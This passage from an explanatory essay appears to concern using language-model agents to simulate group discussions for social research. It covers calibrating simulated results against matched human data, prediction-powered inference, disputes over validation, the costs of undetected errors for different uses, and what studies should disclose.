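Calibration doesn't require the agents to be accurate. Suppose a researcher scores how far each group agrees at the end of a discussion, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Across 10,000 simulated discussions, the average score is 0.80. The researcher then draws 100 of the 10,000 set-ups at random, recruits people who fit the personas, and has them hold the same discussions. The human groups average 0.62, compared with 0.79 for the agents in the same 100 set-ups.

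The corrected mean is the mean of all the simulated discussions plus the average human-minus-simulated gap in the matched ones:

corrected mean = 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.79) = 0.63

The simulation moves the estimate itself only 0.01 above the human average. Agents scored slightly lower in the 100 matched set-ups than in the full 10,000, which suggests that the random draw picked set-ups with slightly less agreement than usual. The correction adjusts the estimate for this.

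The simulation's other contribution is precision. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, and so do the simulated ones, while the gap between a human discussion and its simulated counterpart has a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. The calibrated estimate depends mainly on the average gap, so its standard error is about 0.25/√100, or 0.025. (The 10,000 simulated discussions add too little uncertainty to matter.)

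| Basis of the estimate | Mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated discussions, uncorrected | 0.80 | 0.003 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| 100 human discussions | 0.62 | 0.030 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Both, with calibration | 0.63 | 0.025 | 0.58 to 0.68 |

Without simulation, the researcher would need (0.30/0.025)² = 144 human discussions to reach a standard error of 0.025. Adding the simulated discussions to the 100 human ones therefore improves precision as much as adding about 44 more human discussions. At the prices in the first section, those 44 would cost about $410, and 10,000 simulated ones on a local computer about $50. The saving is much smaller than the thousandfold difference in price suggests, because the researcher still has to pay for the first 100.

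Calibration can also make an estimate worse. If the gap had a standard deviation of 0.40, the 100 human discussions would be worth only 56, and the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation. A refinement called prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving the simulation an adjustable weight, *λ*:

corrected mean = human mean + *λ* × (mean of all simulated − mean of matched simulated)

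With *λ* = 1 this is the same correction as before, and with *λ* = 0 it uses only the human data. The researcher chooses the value of *λ* that gives the smallest uncertainty. In the example the best value is about 0.65, which would make the 100 human discussions as informative as about 174, rather than 144.

Gains in actual studies have been smaller. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted by a model. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another study, based on 100 human responses to two large surveys, the gain was up to 14%. For a simple average, a gain of 13% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between simulated and human answers. Better models should raise this correlation, but only up to a limit, because the same person often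 answers the same question differently on another day.

### What calibration requires

The researcher has to choose the matched cases at random, or at least know how likely each case was to be chosen. If only students volunteer for the 100 human discussions, the gap of 0.17 applies to students, and agents playing pensioners may be wrong by a different amount. Reweighting can correct some of this bias when the researcher knows how the volunteers differ from everyone else.

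The population and the task must also be the same. Researchers can't use a gap measured in debates about electric scooters to correct simulated debates about a car ban. *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2026), which tested ways to imitate users in English and German, similarly concludes that researchers should validate a simulation in the setting where they fitted its components.

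The matched human data must not be used to build the simulation. If a researcher rewrites the prompts until the agents resemble these 100 groups, the measured gap will be small for those groups but may still be large in the other 9,900 set-ups. The sample size is the number of discussions, so 100 groups of seven people count as 100 cases, not 700.

A comparison needs matched data under each condition, because the gap may differ between conditions. With 100 matched discussions under each of two styles, and the same standard deviations as before, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 0.035. Its 95% interval extends about 0.07 in each direction, so a researcher could not distinguish an effect of 0.05 from zero, however many simulated discussions they added.

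Even when every condition holds, calibration corrects only the quantity the researcher measured. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* is one of the more optimistic papers about replacing human experiments, but its guarantees cover only averages, not the full distribution of responses. It also excludes qualitative research, studies of why people behave as they do, safety-critical applications and situations with no counterpart in the training data.

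Calibration corrects the mean but doesn't change the transcripts. A corrected mean of 0.63 doesn't show whether Robert, the simulated electrician, had a good reason to accept the car ban at turn 9, so anyone who quotes his concession to explain why groups agree is relying on uncalibrated data. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* warns against interpreting such individual trajectories at all, because a researcher can hardly verify a single agent's decision or distinguish it from a hallucination.

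### The dispute over legitimate uses

Researchers disagree about whether these shortcomings are temporary. Anthis and colleagues name five problems, all of which they consider tractable: too little variety, bias in how models portray particular groups, sycophancy, poor performance in new settings, and "alienness" (human-like answers that come from mechanisms unlike human ones). They point to a study that built agents from long interviews with 1,052 people. The agents predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

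One remedy they suggest is to ask the model to predict, as an expert, how people will respond, instead of asking it to play a person. This might reduce the pull towards agreement, but researchers studying discussions would lose the exchange of arguments they wanted to simulate. For example, a model asked to estimate how many electricians would accept a car ban produces a number and no conversation.

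Rossi and colleagues doubt that better models would remove the main difficulty. Data on some groups are scarce because their members don't want to take part in research or because nobody has thought to ask them, so there may be nothing to compare a simulation with. They also argue that researchers trust a model because it reproduces what is already known about people. If it then produced something fundamentally new, researchers would lose that reason to trust it.

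Anthis and colleagues suggest publishing a simulation's predictions before anyone collects the human data, preferably alongside forecasts by human experts. If people then behave in the surprising way the simulation predicted, nobody can dismiss the result as recall. As of 2025, they had not seen anyone do this. The proposal resolves the dilemma for any question that researchers can eventually test with people. It doesn't help them study people they can't reach or situations they can't create, which are among the most attractive uses of simulation.

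A review of current practice gives the sceptics some support. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews studies that put language models into agent-based models. Its preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reports that researchers address validation poorly and that many rely only on subjective assessments. *GABM Validity* summarises the review as finding that validation is often ad hoc and has little to do with the simulation's final outcome. An example would be a study of persuasion that asks readers only whether the comments sound natural.

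*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* examined 21 studies in detail. Fourteen compared their agents with human data or published findings about people. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked whether the agents varied, and most of those nine found less variety than among people. The paper proposes asking whether a research question could still be answered if every agent behaved like the average person. Such agents might still show whether average opinion rises or falls, but they could not show whether a minority can block a consensus, because that depends on people who differ from the average.

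The same paper supports cautious claims about broad patterns when simulated averages match human ones but variety is low. It advises more caution about exact proportions, and the most about individual behaviour. Researchers in 18 of the 21 studies limited their claims to broad patterns, which the paper describes as encouraging. But simulations can also get broad patterns wrong. In the DEBATE comparison, people's private opinions moved towards disagreement on average, while those of their simulated twins moved towards agreement.

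Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, raise a different objection. They argue that language-model agents would often be unsuitable even if they behaved realistically, because a model is useful when it simplifies. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads. In its agent-based form, each person who doesn't yet have the product may adopt it each year for either of two reasons. Advertising persuades them with probability *p*, and their contacts persuade them with probability *q* multiplied by the share of those contacts who already have it. If *q* is 0.15 and 40% of someone's contacts have the product, the chance of adopting through contacts is 6% that year. A researcher can change *q* and see how the speed of adoption changes.

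Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing these rules with conversations between agents. The researcher has to let one short chat represent a year of contact, and to keep the agents on topic without scripting them. If the prompt tells agents how to decide, the conversations become unnecessary. An agent also has to change enough to develop over the years, but if it changes easily, its character becomes inconsistent. The researcher ends up with thousands of pages of text and no equivalent of *q* to adjust.

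This is a thought experiment, and parts of it don't apply to a simulated discussion. Each simulated turn represents one turn of conversation, so the problem with years disappears. Researchers can also isolate some causes by experiment, for instance by hiding the other participants' comments from an agent. Zeng and colleagues list deliberation, the framing of arguments, training and role play among the areas that suit language-model agents. But they exclude work that depends on how characters change over time, and a study of persuasion is about characters who change their minds. They rate the fit as strong for helping a group of people reach a shared understanding, mixed for prediction and weak for explanation.

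Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, reach a similar ranking with four tiers:

| Use | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Interactive environments and serious games, which teach or train | High value, with safeguards against factual errors |
| Exploring ideas | Defensible if the pattern survives new random seeds, reworded prompts and other models, and if evidence could refute it |
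| Explaining behaviour or confirming a theory | Only if the language model is a limited part of a rule-based simulation, and the combination explains more than simple rules alone |
| Precise prediction | Not supported |

They add that the rigor of a rule-based simulation can make the language model inside it seem more credible than it is. Likewise, a carefully designed rule for choosing speakers doesn't make what the agents write more valid.

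The third tier conflicts less than it seems to with the case for calibration, which allows confirmatory claims without any rule-based model. A calibrated study can estimate how much a facilitator changes agreement among people, and the human sample ensures the estimate is valid, but the study can't explain why the facilitator has that effect. Taillandier and colleagues are mainly concerned with explanations, and transcripts alone aren't enough for those under either approach.

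### What a hidden error would cost

None of these positions rules out simulated discussions altogether. Even Rossi and colleagues accept them for prototyping research and testing initial hypotheses, as long as researchers keep questioning their reliability. It therefore makes sense to grade uses by how much damage an undetected behavioural error would do.

| Use | Cost of a hidden behavioural error | Human data needed |
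|---|---|---|
| Debugging the software | Almost none | None |
| Finding faults in a model | A false alarm or a missed fault | Human comments, to confirm the fault |
| Generating hypotheses | A wasted study or an overlooked idea | A later study with people |
| Estimating effects on people | A false finding | Matched data under every condition |
| Setting policy | Harm to people outside the study | Evidence from those affected |
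| Training other models | The error passes into the new model | Human discussions for training and testing |

Simulated discussions are well suited to debugging because a program that loses every third comment will do so whether or not the agents' comments make sense. The main risk is incomplete testing, since agents that always reply never trigger the code that handles participants who don't.

A single failure in a simulation can reveal a fault in a model. The over-eager facilitators, for example, also called for intervention too often when given human comments. A success is much less informative and can't show that a model has no faults, because a facilitator that works well with agreeable agents may fail with a stubborn person.

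Even when a study with people will follow, using a simulation to choose which hypotheses to test can be useless if it finds effects whether or not they exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Suppose one model had both rates, and 100 out of 1,000 hypotheses were true. The simulation would flag 81 true hypotheses and 747 false ones. Just under 10% of the flagged hypotheses would be true, which is no better than choosing at random.

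That is close to a worst case, because both rates are maximums and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Researchers can also pick the largest simulated effects instead of every significant one. In four other experiments, a model predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Nobody knows how reliable it is in general to rank simulated effects by size. The paper suggests that laboratories publish their simulated screening results with the human results that followed, so that others can find out.

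When a simulation is used to estimate effects on people, an agent's unwarranted concession can become a false finding, so these estimates need calibration or an ordinary human study. Errors are more serious when the estimates inform policy, because they harm people who had no part in the research. If agents playing tradespeople accept a car ban too easily, a city might decide that tradespeople don't need an exemption. Average results may also be least reliable on the most sensitive policy topics. In the replication of 156 experiments, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for topics such as race and gender.

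Anthis and colleagues hope that simulations will one day test large policies that no experiment could, with human studies checking individual parts. For now, a city could more safely use a simulated debate to list possible objections to put to residents. An invented objection would then take up only a few minutes of a meeting, and residents could add any objections the agents missed if the meeting leaves time for that.

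Training other models on the transcripts is the hardest use to assess. Anthis and colleagues list it among the promising uses of simulation but don't test it. Correcting the average results can't help, because the new model learns from individual comments. If simulated opponents often give way after a courteous reply, a facilitator trained on those transcripts may learn that courtesy settles disputes. It would do well in tests with simulated participants, which also give way to courtesy, and its weakness would appear only with real users. The risk is lower if the new model learns only when to speak or how to format a summary. In either case, the final test should use human discussions.

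### What a study should disclose

A study of simulated discussions should state which of these uses it is for and which people, if any, its conclusions cover. It should also report the exact version of the model, the date its training data end, the full prompts and personas, how much of the conversation each agent saw, and the rule for choosing speakers. If the researcher rewrote the prompts, the study should say how often and why. Rossi and colleagues ask researchers to go beyond listing prompts and consider where the model is likely to be wrong and what is missing from its output.

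A study that compares its simulation with people should report who took part, how the researcher selected them, and whether anyone adjusted the simulation to fit their data. It should give the spread of results as well as the average. If the researcher calibrated the results, the study should show the estimate from the human data alone next to the calibrated one, so readers can judge what the simulation added.

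*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* also recommends searching for studies that contradict one's own. For example, one study of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games found that models were more forgiving than people, while another found that models never cooperated again after a betrayal. Different models or prompts may explain the conflict, but someone who reads only one of the studies won't know about it.

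If a study doesn't compare its agents with people, researchers should say so in the abstract and word the results as findings about agents. For example, the transcripts can support "Agents playing opponents of the ban gave way in 40% of discussions", but not "Opponents of the ban gave way in 40% of discussions", which is a claim about people and needs human data.
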